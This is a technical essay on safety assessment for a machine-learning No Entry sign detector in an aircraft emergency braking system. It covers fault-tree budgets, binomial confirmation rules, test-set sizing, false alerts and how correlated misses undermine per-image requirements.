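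The assurance level is harder to settle. Under ARP4754, if an interlock developed to level A guards against a catastrophic failure, the other independent contributor can have a lower level, but no lower than C. This is consistent with the level of the sign classifier's braking variant. However, EASA does not currently allow assurance levels to be reduced for items within a learnt component. On a strict reading, a component with any path to the brakes during take-off would need level A, which EASA does not yet accept for learnt components. An applicant would need to agree with the agency early on how much credit to give the interlock.

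Failure to brake when needed is easier to rate if the pilot remains responsible for stopping, because the situation is then the same as in an aircraft without an AEBS. The failure would be much more serious if an operator used automatic braking to justify less attention from the crew, such as having one pilot complete checklists while the other taxis alone.

### From the top event to the learnt component

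Pai's fault tree covers only the alert. Its top event is a malfunction of the alert, which can take either of two forms, an alert that nothing requires or the absence of one that is needed. Below it, the tree branches as follows:

- The flight warning system malfunctions and shows the wrong indication.
- The flight warning system's alerting logic contains an error.
- The braking controller malfunctions and sends the wrong signal.

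The controller can malfunction because its decision logic is wrong or because it receives a wrong input from the learnt component, which has either confirmed a sign that does not exist or failed to confirm one that does. Pai treats this malfunction of the learnt component as a basic event with its own probability, so the tree does not break it down further. Another basic event combines the random hardware failures that could lead to the same result. Logic errors in the controller and the flight warning system have no assigned probability, as is usual for conventional software.

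Any one of these faults can cause the top event, so their probabilities add up, and the learnt component gets only part of the total. Pai keeps the shares from the 2024 assessment, which allotted 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight to signs that the system fails to confirm. The top-level limit of 10⁻³ per flight hour amounts to 4 × 10⁻³ over a four-hour flight, so the learnt component's share is a tenth of the total. Comparing the two published figures without converting them would wrongly give 40%.

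Pai then considers only approaches to a real sign, so every malfunction of the learnt component is a failure to confirm the sign. He allocates the whole share to missed signs and none to false confirmations, though both are part of the top event. He acknowledges that leaving out false positives makes the requirements more optimistic than they should be.

How strict a per-flight limit is depends on how many opportunities there are for each error. There are about two opportunities per flight to miss a sign, but a false confirmation can occur at any time during taxi. Twenty minutes of taxi at ten images a second produces 12,000 images, or 1,000 separate sets of twelve. If false confirmations had the same limit as missed signs, 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, the probability of one in each set could be no more than 4 × 10⁻⁷. The limit for each opportunity to miss a sign would be about 2 × 10⁻⁴, which is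 500 times higher.

### A missing alert and a lost function

Pai's main correction is to the classification of missed signs. In the 2024 assessment, Dmitriev and colleagues recognised unnecessary alerts as a malfunction but placed missing alerts under loss of the alert function. Pai considers this an error, because a wrong output from the detector can cause a missing alert while the AEBS and the flight warning system are both available and working.

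The original version has some merit, because functional hazard assessment classifies failures by their effects, and a crew approaching a sign hears nothing in either case. Both conditions are minor, so the correction leaves the 10⁻³ limit unchanged. Forsberg and colleagues make a similar choice for the Smart Eye, whose fault tree for loss of reference objects includes a branch for a network that detects nothing.

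The comparison supports Pai. A pilot using Smart Eye expects to see reference objects at the decision height, so the pilot notices if they are missing and goes around. An AEBS is silent almost all the time, and its silence normally means there is no problem, so a crew cannot tell a missed sign from a clear taxiway.

The two conditions also need different remedies. A lost function usually results from a fault that a self-test can find, so the crew can be warned and the part replaced. A self-test finds nothing wrong when a computer correctly runs a network that has a blind spot. A second identical unit protects against a power failure but misses the same sign. Engineers who put both conditions under one heading may therefore wrongly count a self-test or a spare computer as protection against missed signs.

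### Per hour, per flight or per sign

The 2024 assessment halved the 4 × 10⁻⁴ to get a final budget of 2 × 10⁻⁴ for the learnt component. According to Pai, this accounts for an average of two signs per flight and an average flight of four hours. He gives the result as a probability "per flight" in some places and "per taxi operation" in others, which changes the requirement.

The figures make sense if the final budget is per sign. The learnt component's share was probably 10⁻⁴ per flight hour to begin with. Over four hours this becomes 4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, and dividing it between two signs gives 2 × 10⁻⁴ for each. In general, for an hourly share b, an average flight time T and n signs per flight, the permitted probability of failing to confirm a given sign is

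q = bT/n

If 2 × 10⁻⁴ is read literally as a limit per flight, it allows only 10⁻⁴ for each of the two signs, which makes the requirement twice as strict. A limit per taxi operation is equivalent to a limit per sign if an aircraft taxis twice per flight, once before take-off and once after landing, and encounters one sign each time. Pai's formal requirement fits this reading because it limits the probability of not detecting "an NER sign per taxi operation" (NER is his abbreviation for a No Entry sign). A real specification would have to state the unit explicitly.

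The formula also shows that hourly limits have an odd effect when a function works only on the ground. The table keeps the hourly share at 10⁻⁴ and varies the operation.

| Operation | Average flight (hours) | Signs per flight | Permitted failures per sign |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short flights | 1 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |
| Published case | 4 | 2 | 2 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Long-haul flights | 10 | 2 | 5 × 10⁻⁴ |
| Published flight time, more signs | 4 | 8 | 5 × 10⁻⁵ |

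Aviation convention averages risk over flight time, and an aircraft on shorter flights passes more signs per hour flown. An aircraft on one-hour flights would therefore need a detector ten times better than one on ten-hour flights, even if both taxied past the same signs at the same airport. For the AEBS, a limit per sign is most useful because it does not change with flight length, and engineers can test it directly by counting approaches to signs.

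The severity rating has a larger effect than any of these choices. If the alert were rated major, the same allocation would leave 2 × 10⁻⁶ per sign, or one failure in 500,000 approaches. If the alert really is minor, a European applicant does not have to prove the figure by calculation. Pai's numbers are therefore most useful as an example of the method for functions whose ratings require the calculation.

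### Should a fault tree include a model's performance?

Conventional practice would leave the detector's errors out of the fault tree, as it does with errors in ordinary software. ARP4761A provides only for hardware failures as basic events, each with a failure rate, and a trained network has no such rate.

Pai argues in defence that a fault tree can use any valid probability, whether or not it comes from a failure rate, and that the network's long-run proportion of wrong answers is a valid probability. He uses the tree only to set a requirement for the network, and the developer still has to show by other means that the finished network meets it.

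Leaving the detector's errors out of the fault tree would also make the calculated malfunction rate the same however often the detector failed. If an AEBS's hardware fails once in 100,000 hours and its detector misses one sign in ten, a tree containing only hardware failures would give the alert a malfunction rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour, well within the limit. The rate would not change if the detector missed half the signs. Errors in conventional software are not given a probability either, but its developers try to find and correct every error that matters. Developers of a trained network expect errors to remain and can measure roughly how often they occur, so leaving them out ignores a known cause of failure.

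EASA takes much the same position as Pai. Where a safety assessment needs numbers, the agency wants applicants to use performance metrics to estimate the probability of each failure mode conservatively. It suggests that the applicant first list the ways the model can fail and choose a metric for each. The applicant then converts the metrics into probabilities, adds a margin because performance may be worse on new data, and calculates how later processing, such as detection confirmation, changes the result. But EASA concedes in a footnote that relating probability in machine learning to safety analysis is challenging and needs further study.

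*AI Safety* (2025), a paper from the European Rotorcraft Forum, responds to EASA's request by reporting a direct connection between the performance metrics of a yes-or-no classifier and its failure modes. For models that estimate a quantity, Dalla Corte proposes counting how often the error exceeds a safe threshold, but he lists a failure probability per flight hour under future developments. The AEBS assessment needs this probability, and calculating it requires knowing how many signs an aircraft passes.

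Forsberg and colleagues include no failure rates in their fault tree for the Smart Eye's most serious failure, which is catastrophic. Instead, they rely on the system checking each detected object against a stored database of the runway. A wrong object then reaches the pilot only if the network is wrong and the database is corrupt or out of date, which they judge extremely unlikely. The check is sensible, but without an estimate of how often the network errs, nobody can confirm that the probability of both failures together is below 10⁻⁹ per flight hour.

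The most serious objection to Pai's number is that it can't be interpreted like a hardware failure rate, because the detector's failures may be concentrated at particular signs. Suppose the world's airports had 5,000 No Entry signs, aircraft passed them all equally often, and the detector always missed one sign but never the others. The average failure rate would be 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign, exactly the budget. Hardware failures at this rate would be spread across different aircraft and airports, whereas the detector would fail for every aircraft at the same sign, leaving crews there with no protection.

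EASA warns applicants to take into account that such error figures are averages. It also asks them to find the parts of the operational design domain where errors are concentrated, then change the architecture or restrict the system's use there. For the AEBS, an applicant could set a separate limit for each important condition, such as low sun or a wet lens, in addition to the overall limit of 2 × 10⁻⁴. This would require many more test images, because the detector would have to pass in each condition separately.

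## Turning the budget into requirements on the network

Under the budget, the learnt component may miss two No Entry signs in 10,000, or 2 × 10⁻⁴ per sign. A network developer can't test a detector directly against that figure, because the detector processes single images and the budget covers whole approaches to a sign. Pai connects the two with a short probability calculation. The resulting requirement is surprisingly lenient, since the detector may miss about one image in eight.

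### Seven misses out of twelve

The system needs at least six detections in twelve images to confirm the sign, so confirmation fails at the seventh miss. In general, with n images and a threshold of k detections, confirmation fails at n − k + 1 misses.

Pai treats each image as an independent trial with the same miss probability p, like a throw of a biased coin. The probability that the detector misses the first seven images and finds the sign in the other five is p⁷(1 − p)⁵. Seven misses can fall among twelve images in 792 different ways, so the probability of exactly seven is 792p⁷(1 − p)⁵. Adding the corresponding terms for eight to twelve misses gives the binomial formula

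P(sign not confirmed) = Σ C(12, i) · pⁱ · (1 − p)¹²⁻ⁱ, for i = 7 to 12

where C(12, i) is the number of ways to choose i images out of twelve. The table works this out for the two values of p that matter most in Pai's paper.

| Misses in the sequence | Number of ways | Failures per million signs, p = 0.1 | Failures per million signs, p = 0.124 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 792 | 46.8 | 184.2 |
| 8 | 495 | 3.2 | 16.3 |
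| 9 to 12 | 299 | 0.2 | 1.1 |
| Total | | About 50 (5 × 10⁻⁵) | About 200 (2 × 10⁻⁴) |

A miss probability p of 0.124 therefore uses up the whole budget. Pai requires 0.1, which uses a quarter of it. Nearly all failures come from sequences with exactly seven misses, so their frequency rises roughly with the seventh power of p. Raising p by 24%, from 0.1 to 0.124, makes failures four times as frequent.

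Pai also considers thresholds of five and seven detections, and reads a permitted miss probability of about 0.087 to 0.177 from a graph. Solving the formula gives slightly stricter values, 0.083 for seven detections and 0.172 for five.

These figures also depend on having time for all twelve images. If an aircraft brakes at 3.6 m/s², as the A380 did in its brake test, and the pilot has to react first, the detector has only about 0.4 seconds. That is enough for four images, so the system could never collect six detections in time. If the rule required two detections out of four instead, the permitted miss probability would fall from 0.124 to about 0.037, so an aircraft with weaker brakes needs a better network.

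### The looser values of 2024

The 2024 assessment by Dmitriev and colleagues allowed a miss probability of up to 0.19 and required only five detections. According to Pai, it used a Poisson distribution, which describes rare events with very many opportunities to occur. That distribution is a poor fit here because there are only twelve images and the miss probability can be almost one in five. It even gives a small probability to thirteen misses in twelve images.

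With the 2024 values, confirmation fails at eight misses, and the binomial formula gives a failure probability of 4.0 × 10⁻⁴. That is twice the final budget but matches the budget before the 2024 team halved it. The team may have compared the miss rate with the unhalved figure, although the match could be a coincidence.

The choice of distribution doesn't explain the looser values, because here the Poisson distribution gives higher failure probabilities than the binomial and so leads to stricter requirements. For a miss probability of 0.19 and a threshold of five, it gives a failure probability of about 2.5 × 10⁻³, six times the binomial result. For Pai's own values, it gives 2.5 × 10⁻⁴, which would put his detector just over the limit. Pai calls the justification for the 2024 values weak but notes that the 2024 paper acknowledges that a binomial distribution is more precise.

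### A budget 100 times stricter

If a missing alert were classed as major instead of minor, the budget would be 100 times smaller, but the permitted miss probability p would only halve because failures rise so steeply with p. The table extends the calculation to all four severity classes, keeping six detections out of twelve and the same budget allocation.

| Severity of a missing alert | Budget per sign | Permitted miss probability per image |
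|---|---|---|
| Minor | 2 × 10⁻⁴ | 0.124 |
| Major | 2 × 10⁻⁶ | 0.062 |
| Hazardous | 2 × 10⁻⁸ | 0.031 |
| Catastrophic | 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ | 0.016 |

According to the last row, a detector that misses about one image in 60 would be good enough for a function whose failure destroys aircraft. No certification authority would accept that, because the calculation assumes that misses are independent. Successive images of a sign are nearly identical, so whatever makes the detector miss one will often make it miss the next. The binomial formula is reasonable for setting a first target for a minor function, but the stricter the budget, the more the result depends on an assumption that Pai himself says the real images do not meet.

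### The ten requirements

Pai writes ten requirements, but only six are distinct because four pairs each state the same limit twice, once as a maximum for failures and once as a minimum for successes.

| Subject | Limit | The same limit, reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Learnt component, per sign | Probability of not confirming the sign below 2 × 10⁻⁴ | Probability of confirming it at least 0.9998 |
| Confirmation rule | Confirm if at least 6 of 12 images contain a detection | Do not confirm if at least 7 contain none |
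| Detector, per image | Miss probability at most 0.1 | Detection probability at least 0.9 |
| Detector, in test | False negative rate at most 0.1 | Recall at least 0.9 |
| Detector, in operation | Generalisation error at most 0.124 | None |
| Detector, per sequence | Tolerable miss ratio at most 0.187 | None |

Recall is the share of images containing a sign in which the detector finds the sign. Recall is the requirement a developer would use every day, because anyone with labelled images can measure it.

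The limits of 0.124 and 0.1 conflict. For images that contain a sign, the generalisation error is the miss probability, so a detector with a true miss probability of 0.11 meets the first limit but violates the second. It makes more sense to apply 0.124 to the true miss rate, which nobody can observe, and 0.1 to the rate measured in testing. The difference is then a margin for measurement error, which is how Pai uses it when he calculates the number of test images.

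A specification would also need to define a detection more closely. Pai counts a hit only if the detector identifies the sign correctly and draws the box around it in the right place. He does not state how closely the box must fit, and a strict criterion could lower the measured recall from 0.95 to 0.85 for the same network. Nothing on board can check the box, so the confirmation rule would presumably count a badly placed detection like any other. Pai's definition is cautious in this respect, because some detections scored as misses in a test would have helped to trigger the alert in service.

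### The tolerable miss ratio

Pai describes the tolerable miss ratio as the permitted proportion of misses in a sequence of twelve. He takes the average number of misses and adds one standard deviation, the usual measure of how far results spread around an average:

(np + √(np(1 − p))) / n = (1.2 + 1.04) / 12 ≈ 0.187

This amounts to 2.24 misses, so a sequence with three would break the limit. But a detector with p = 0.1, which meets the per-image requirement, misses three or more images in about 11% of sequences. The system still confirms the sign in nearly all of these sequences, because only about one in 2,200 of them contains the seven misses that make confirmation fail.

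Applying the ratio to the long-run average instead makes it far too weak. A detector that missed 18.7% of all images would fail to confirm about 2.6 signs in 1,000, which is 13 times the budget. The ratio might be useful in testing, where three or more misses in clearly more than 11% of sequences would be a warning. As a pass-or-fail requirement, it adds nothing useful to the limit on recall.

### Generalisation error as a failure probability

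Pai connects these requirements to machine learning theory through the zero-one loss, which scores each wrong answer as one and each right answer as zero. The average score in operation is the generalisation error, so it equals the failure probability. Developers usually train networks with other loss functions, which also reflect how confident an answer was or how well a box fits. They therefore can't convert a low training loss directly into a failure probability and have to count the wrong answers separately.

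The result also depends on which images go into the average. Of the 12,000 images that the camera takes in 20 minutes of taxi, only about 24 fall within the two detection windows, one for each sign. If those were the only images with a sign, a detector that always output "no sign" would be wrong 0.2% of the time. Its generalisation error over the whole taxi would be far below 0.124, even though it would never give a warning. Pai avoids this problem by considering only approaches to a real sign, and a specification would need the same restriction.

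Pai also proposes that the 0.124 cover abnormal images, such as those with glare or a dirty lens. Machine learning researchers usually treat robustness to such images as a separate property, but he would divide the permitted error between abnormal and ordinary images. For example, if 4% of images were degraded and the detector missed half of them, they would use up 0.02 of the total and leave 0.104 for ordinary images. This is sensible for a safety assessment, because a missed warning has the same consequences for the crew whatever caused it. Pai leaves the details to future work.

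### How many test images

A test measures the miss rate on a sample, and the true rate may be higher. To limit the difference, Pai uses Hoeffding's inequality, which holds for any set of η independent samples, whatever their distribution:

P(|true rate − measured rate| > ε) ≤ 2e^(−2ηε²)

Here ε is the tolerance, the largest difference the developer will accept. Setting the right-hand side equal to δ, the permitted chance of a larger difference, and solving for the number of samples gives

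η ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

Pai sets the tolerance at 0.012, half the margin between 0.1 and 0.124, and δ at 10⁻³. The formula then requires 26,393 independent images, each containing a sign. If the detector misses the sign in exactly 10% of them, its true miss rate should be no higher than 0.112. At that rate, the binomial formula gives a failure probability of about 10⁻⁴ per sign, which is half the budget.

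Hoeffding's inequality is pessimistic because it has to hold even for a miss rate of 50%, where random variation is greatest. If the developer already expects a rate near 10%, a normal approximation gives

η ≈ z² · p(1 − p) / ε²

where z is 3.29 for the same δ. This requires only about 6,800 images, or 8,200 with the more cautious p = 0.124. Pai accepts that such methods can give more favourable numbers where their assumptions hold. Either way, the number refers to independent images, and twelve frames from one approach don't count as twelve.

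Pai chose δ to match the order of magnitude of the safety objective, 10⁻³ per flight hour. But that objective limits how often the alert may malfunction, whereas δ is the chance that one test campaign gives a misleading result. An authority could easily ask for a smaller δ, since reducing it to 10⁻⁶ raises the requirement only to about 50,400 images. Halving the tolerance, however, quadruples the number of images.

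The formula is valid only if the developer fixes the network before looking at the test results. If a team compares 100 candidate networks on the same images and keeps the best, its score may be partly luck. Correcting for this with the union bound, a standard method, raises the requirement to about 42,400. The formula as Pai gives it also doesn't apply to the training images, because they have shaped the network, although he suggests using the procedure to size both datasets.

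### The missing limit on false alerts

None of the ten requirements limits how often the detector reports a sign that is not there. Pai assumes that nothing in view could be mistaken for a No Entry sign, and leaves false positives to future work. He suggests a multinomial model, which would allow more than two outcomes per image. A simpler estimate is possible with the same binomial reasoning and three assumptions:

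- The aircraft taxis for 20 minutes per flight.
- The detector processes ten images a second, or 12,000 per flight.
- The learnt component may falsely confirm a sign once in 2,500 flights (4 × 10⁻⁴ per flight, the same limit as for missed signs).

The answer also depends on how the system groups the images, which Pai does not specify. If each set of twelve began where the last one ended, most approaches would be split between two sets. The second set would usually be completed too late, because there is only time for twelve images in all. A usable system therefore has to reassess the latest twelve images after every new one.

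In such a system, a false confirmation begins when the number of detections rises from five to six. The newest image must be a false positive, the image that drops out must not be one, and the eleven in between must contain exactly five. If each image has an independent false positive probability f, this happens at any given image with probability

462 · f⁶ · (1 − f)⁷

Over 12,000 images, the expected number of false confirmations reaches 4 × 10⁻⁴ when f is about 0.021. The next table repeats the calculation for the other two thresholds and shows the permitted miss probability for each.

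| Detections needed out of 12 | Permitted miss probability | Permitted false positive probability |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.172 | 0.010 |
| 6 | 0.124 | 0.021 |
| 7 | 0.083 | 0.037 |

The threshold thus trades one kind of error against the other, so a developer has to consider false alerts as well as missed signs when choosing it. Shortening the sequence tightens the requirement on false alerts much more than the requirement on missed signs. When the rule is two detections out of four, as it is for the aircraft with weaker brakes, the permitted false positive probability drops from 0.021 to about 0.0001.

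A value of 0.021 allows about 250 false positives per flight, but only if they are scattered evenly over the taxi. In practice, false positives tend to come from particular objects. A red panel that stays in view for five seconds and looks like a sign in every image produces 50 false positives in a row, which are certain to cause a false confirmation. Meeting one such panel every 2,500 flights would use up the whole limit, even if the detector made no other mistakes. For false alerts, a catalogue of objects that resemble the sign may therefore be more useful than an average rate.

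Counting false alerts also tightens the requirement on missed signs, because the fault tree gives the learnt component one budget for both. If the two errors share it equally, the budget for a missed sign falls to 10⁻⁴ and the permitted miss probability to about 0.111. Pai's test limit of 0.1 would still be acceptable, but the margin between it and the permitted probability would shrink by more than half, and the same Hoeffding calculation would require more than 120,000 images.

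### Fixed percentages instead of a derivation

In his thesis on helicopter systems, Dalla Corte sets performance requirements without starting from a probability budget. His measure, the exceedance rate, is the proportion of a network's estimates whose error exceeds a threshold τ. A network has to meet three requirements:

- **Global:** over the whole test set, the exceedance rate may be at most 10% − ε if the worst failure is minor and 5% − ε if it is major. The margin ε allows for worse performance in service, and the chance that it proves too small may be at most 10⁻⁴.
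- **Local:** in the conditions where the network performs worst, the rate may reach 15% for minor failures and 7.5% for major ones. If it is higher, the developer must exclude those conditions from the operational design domain or improve the network.
- **Operational tolerance:** the threshold τ may not exceed the largest error that is acceptable in operation. This comes from a regulation if one exists, otherwise from a comparable conventional system, and failing that from engineering judgement agreed with the authority.

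Dalla Corte describes the percentages as ambitious but achievable. They are close to the binomial formula's results for the AEBS, which are 12.4% for a minor failure and 6.2% for a major one. This is probably a coincidence, because he sets his limits without accounting for a later step like detection confirmation. A system that acted on each answer alone would have to meet the same 10% limit as one that combined twelve answers. He relies on other measures, such as monitors and fallback functions, to make up the difference, but doesn't calculate how much they contribute.

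The local requirement addresses a gap in Pai's method, which limits only the average, but its own limits are loose. If an AEBS detector missed 15% of images in low sun, the binomial formula would give 6.7 failures per 10,000 signs in that light, more than three times the budget. Dalla Corte accepts weaker performance in such conditions because aircraft spend little time in them.

Dalla Corte's illustration of the method also shows how hard a local limit is to verify. He divides a set of images by light and visibility, and the worst group, night with less than one kilometre of visibility, has an exceedance rate of 4.8%. That is below even the stricter limit of 7.5%, but the group contains only 96 images, so a true rate above 7.5% is still plausible. He deliberately leaves the margin ε out of the local requirement because he fears that adding enough images of rare conditions would make the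 dataset unrepresentative. A developer could avoid this by collecting a separate test set for each difficult condition and weighting the results afterwards.

The thesis applies the requirements to a hypothetical aid that helps helicopter pilots line up with a runway. The aid's network uses twelve seconds of flight data to predict how the helicopter's latitude and longitude will change over the next ten seconds. Dalla Corte takes the tolerance from a navigation standard for approaches, which allows an error of 0.3 nautical miles. He reduces this to about 0.2, or 370 metres, in case both coordinates are wrong at once. Most runways are less than 60 metres wide, so a prediction could be several runway widths off and still count as correct. The threshold seems much too wide for this function, which would make the exceedance rate less meaningful.

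As a possible extension, Dalla Corte shows how to convert an exceedance rate into a failure probability per flight hour. The helicopter system samples its data five times a second. If it also makes five predictions a second, it makes 18,000 an hour, and at an exceedance rate of 5% some of them are practically certain to be wrong. If only k wrong answers in a row cause a failure, he estimates the hourly probability for N predictions as

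(N/k) · pᵏ

For seven errors in a row, or 1.4 seconds of bad guidance, this gives about 2 × 10⁻⁶, which is within the 10⁻⁵ limit for a major failure. For six, it gives about 5 × 10⁻⁵, which exceeds the limit. He also includes a binomial version for a given number of errors within a time window, which is essentially Pai's calculation in reverse.

Dalla Corte keeps this conversion out of his main process because it assumes independent errors, and he lists correlation between consecutive errors among the system's uncertainties. He also doubts whether probability limits designed for hardware suit machine learning. His thesis follows Issue 02 of the concept paper, but European guidance may still change. EASA has released a proposed Issue 03 for consultation, and still described it as proposed in a paper for a September 2026 conference (EASA, 2026).

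## Misses that come together, and what testing has to show

A detector that misses one image in ten meets Pai's requirement, but that is good enough only if the misses are scattered across signs. If it misses all twelve images of every tenth sign, the system fails to confirm one sign in ten, which is 500 times the allowed 2 × 10⁻⁴. Real detectors fall somewhere between these extremes, so a developer has to find out how much a detector's misses cluster on the same signs.

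### Why successive images fail together

The camera takes the twelve images within about 1.2 seconds. They show the same sign from nearly the same angle, in the same light and through the same lens, with any dirt in the same place. A parked truck that hides the sign in one image usually hides it in the next. Because the network is deterministic and processes each image separately, it usually gives the same answer for two nearly identical images, right or wrong.

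Some causes of error last longer than others. *The missing link* (Salay, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of an automated car that misjudges the position of an oncoming vehicle while waiting to turn left. If rain or snow causes the errors, engineers can treat them as independent, presumably because the drops or flakes differ from one image to the next. But if the errors come from how the oncoming vehicle's surface reflects light, they continue through the whole sequence of images.

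Recent work describes both patterns. In tests with small objects, *Following the Flow* (2026) found that existing detectors often worked in short bursts, with few detections in between. *TRIM* (2026) used a network's internal activity to predict its failures in driving scenes, and predictions up to 1.5 seconds ahead were only modestly worse. That is longer than the whole AEBS detection window, which suggests that the conditions behind a failure often outlast the window. The evidence is indirect, because the labels did not show which object the detector had missed. *Albireo* (2026) instead describes "detector flicker", in which a detector briefly loses an object and then finds it again. Flicker does little harm to the AEBS, because its confirmation rule tolerates six misses.

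Distance is another shared cause of misses. *Depth as Prior Knowledge for Object Detection* (2026) reports that one common detector missed distant objects more often than near ones in every dataset tested. The AEBS takes its twelve images between 85 and 68 metres from the sign. If haze or an unusually small sign cut the detector's range to 75 metres, it would miss the first seven images, and the system could not confirm the sign in time.

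### How much correlation the budget allows

Suppose the detector misses a share c of signs in all twelve images, and its misses at the other signs are independent with a probability of 0.1 per image. The binomial formula gives a failure probability of 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ for those other signs, so the budget requires

c + (1 − c) × 5.0 × 10⁻⁵ ≤ 2 × 10⁻⁴

The share c can therefore be at most about 1.5 × 10⁻⁴, or one sign encounter in roughly 6,700. Changing the number of detections needed for confirmation does not help with these signs, because the detector never finds them.

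A test of separate images would not reveal the problem. At the limit, the systematic misses raise the overall miss rate only from 0.1 to 0.100135. Pai's test with 26,393 images has a tolerance of 0.012, about 90 times that increase.

The system can exceed the budget even if the detector finds each sign in some images. Suppose the detector misses the sign in half the images in low sun, which affects 5% of approaches, and in 7.9% of images on other approaches. Its average miss rate is still 10%. Even if the misses within each approach are independent, the system fails to confirm 39% of signs in low sun. Over all approaches, this is about one sign in 50, or nearly 100 times the budget.

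The beta-binomial distribution, a standard extension of the binomial, models the cases in between by giving each sign its own miss probability. The correlation in the next table measures how closely the detector's results for two images of the same sign agree, from 0 (unrelated) to 1 (always the same). The average miss rate is 10% throughout.

| Correlation between images of one sign | Unconfirmed signs per 10,000 | Multiple of the budget |
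|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 0.01 | 1.8 | 0.9 |
| 0.05 | 22 | 11 |
| 0.1 | 81 | 41 |
| 0.5 | 730 | 360 |
| 1 | 1,000 | 500 |

A correlation of 0.01 uses almost the whole budget. At that value, each sign's miss rate typically differs from the 10% average by only three percentage points. Nobody has published the correlation for a No Entry sign detector, but a value this low seems very unlikely for images taken a tenth of a second apart.

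Long runs of misses are a similar problem in automated driving. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) describes a scenario in which a car's tracker loses a stopped vehicle after nine consecutive misses, and five more lead to a crash. If misses were independent and each had a probability of 10%, the probability of 14 in a row would be 10⁻¹⁴. A dirty lens or an oddly painted vehicle could make such a run far more likely.

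### How far Pai's defence holds

Pai accepts that the images are not independent. He says he assumes independence only to set the requirements, and that developers must verify the finished component with real, correlated data. He also argues that random behaviour lies between the best case, in which the detector is always right, and the worst, in which it is always wrong. From this he concludes that the requirements describe the worst behaviour the system can tolerate.

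The defence works for the limit on whole signs but not for the limits on single images. For whole signs, a tester can count the approaches that end without confirmation, however the misses are distributed within them. But a detector that misses every image of one sign in ten, and no others, has a recall of 0.9 and a generalisation error below 0.124, so it meets both single-image requirements and still exceeds the budget 500 times over. If random behaviour lies between the best and worst cases, some detectors with the same average are worse than random, so requirements based on random behaviour can't cover the worst case.

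A driving simulation provides some evidence that long runs of misses matter more than the average detection rate. In *Modeling Perception Errors towards Robust Decision Making in Autonomous Vehicles* (2020), a simulated car followed another vehicle while the researchers varied its perception errors. Detecting the vehicle more often prevented more collisions, but only up to a detection frequency of about 75%. The length of the gaps between detections had a much greater effect. An AEBS developer could therefore report the longest run of misses in each approach along with recall.

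Correlation also weakens Pai's image test. If a developer collected the 26,393 images by taking twelve from each of about 2,200 approaches, and the correlation between images from the same approach were 0.5, they would provide only as much information as about 4,100 independent images. The tolerance would then be roughly 0.031, more than the margin between 0.1 and 0.124. To keep the original tolerance, the developer would need 26,393 independent approaches, with one or more images from each.

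The per-image limit is still useful for comparing networks early in development, when testing complete approaches would be slow. An authority should base its decision on the sign-level limit.

### How many approaches a test needs

If the system fails to confirm a sign with probability q, the probability of no failures in n independent approaches is (1 − q)ⁿ. To show with 95% confidence that q is below a given limit, a developer needs enough approaches to bring this probability down to 0.05 when q equals the limit. The result is approximately

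n ≈ 3/q

A test that permits one or two failures has to be longer.

| Limit per sign | Approaches with no failures | With one failure | With two failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10⁻⁴ (minor) | 15,000 | 23,700 | 31,500 |
| 2 × 10⁻⁶ (major) | 1.5 million | 2.4 million | 3.1 million |

A system that only just meets the limit will probably fail the test. Even a system with a true failure rate of 5 × 10⁻⁵, a quarter of the limit, has a 47% chance of completing 15,000 approaches without a failure. For a 90% chance, the rate would have to be about 7 × 10⁻⁶, or one failure in 140,000 approaches. A developer may therefore prefer a longer test that permits a few failures, but must choose the length of the test in advance.

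With two signs per flight, 15,000 approaches take 7,500 flights. *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing* (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024) reports that Airbus collected video on 400 flights over two years for an autonomous flight project. At that rate, the test would take almost 40 years. An airline with 100 aircraft, each making four flights a day, could finish the test in about 19 days, but would need five years to test against the limit for a major failure condition.

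Such a fleet would pass the same signs repeatedly, so its approaches would not be independent. Suppose its airports had 200 No Entry signs in total. Each sign would appear about 75 times in the test, but if the detector's failures depend mainly on the sign, the effective sample is closer to 200 than to 15,000. Success at 200 randomly chosen signs shows only that the signs the detector always misses make up less than 1.5% of all signs, and that limit is 75 times the budget. More flights between the same airports would not lower it. The developer would have to add airports, or limit the system's use to signs it has already detected in testing.

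Salay and colleagues propose testing separately in each condition, such as rain or poor light, and weighting the results by how often the condition occurs. Engineers can also use a different formula in each condition to relate single images to sequences. For the AEBS, they might use the binomial formula where rain causes the misses and count whole approaches where glare does. Salay and colleagues' formula for sampling error is unsuitable for rare failures because it uses a normal approximation, which gives an error of zero whenever the test contains no failures, even if the test was short.

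The AEBS is easier to test than a system that steers the aircraft, because its detector has no effect on the aircraft's path until the system issues an alert or brakes. A developer can therefore record approaches with ordinary aircraft and play them to the detector later. The developer can also test a new version of the network on the same recordings, provided that they have not been used to improve it. In an autonomous taxiing system that follows the centre line, the network's output steers the aircraft and so partly determines what the camera sees next, as Sharifi, Stocco and Briand (2024) explain in *System Safety Monitoring of Learned Components Using Temporal Metric Forecasting*. Testing such a system requires a simulator that responds to its steering.

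### Failure modes by cause

The table groups the main causes of a miss by how widely each is likely to apply, from a single image to every aircraft that passes a particular sign.

| Cause | What probably shares the failure | How to look for it |
|---|---|---|
| Sensor noise or detector flicker | One or two images | Many single images |
| Distance, haze or a small sign | The first images of an approach | Complete approaches from 85 metres |
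| A vehicle or aircraft in front of the sign | Most of one approach | Staged approaches with objects in the way |
| Low sun, shadow or darkness | All approaches at that place and time of day | The same approach at different hours |
| Dirt or water on the lens | All approaches by that aircraft until the lens is clear | Marks of different sizes in every part of the picture |
| Wrong camera brightness or contrast | All approaches by that aircraft until someone repairs the camera | Combinations of wrong settings |
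| A faded sign or a confusing background | Every aircraft at that sign | Airports absent from the training data |
| A condition missing from the training data | Every aircraft in that condition | A check of the data against the operational design domain |

The best-measured examples come from systems that steer an aircraft along a runway centre line. Their networks estimate the aircraft's position from camera images rather than detecting signs, so their failure rates do not apply to the AEBS. But these systems also use cameras on taxiing aircraft, in similar light and with similar dirt and markings.

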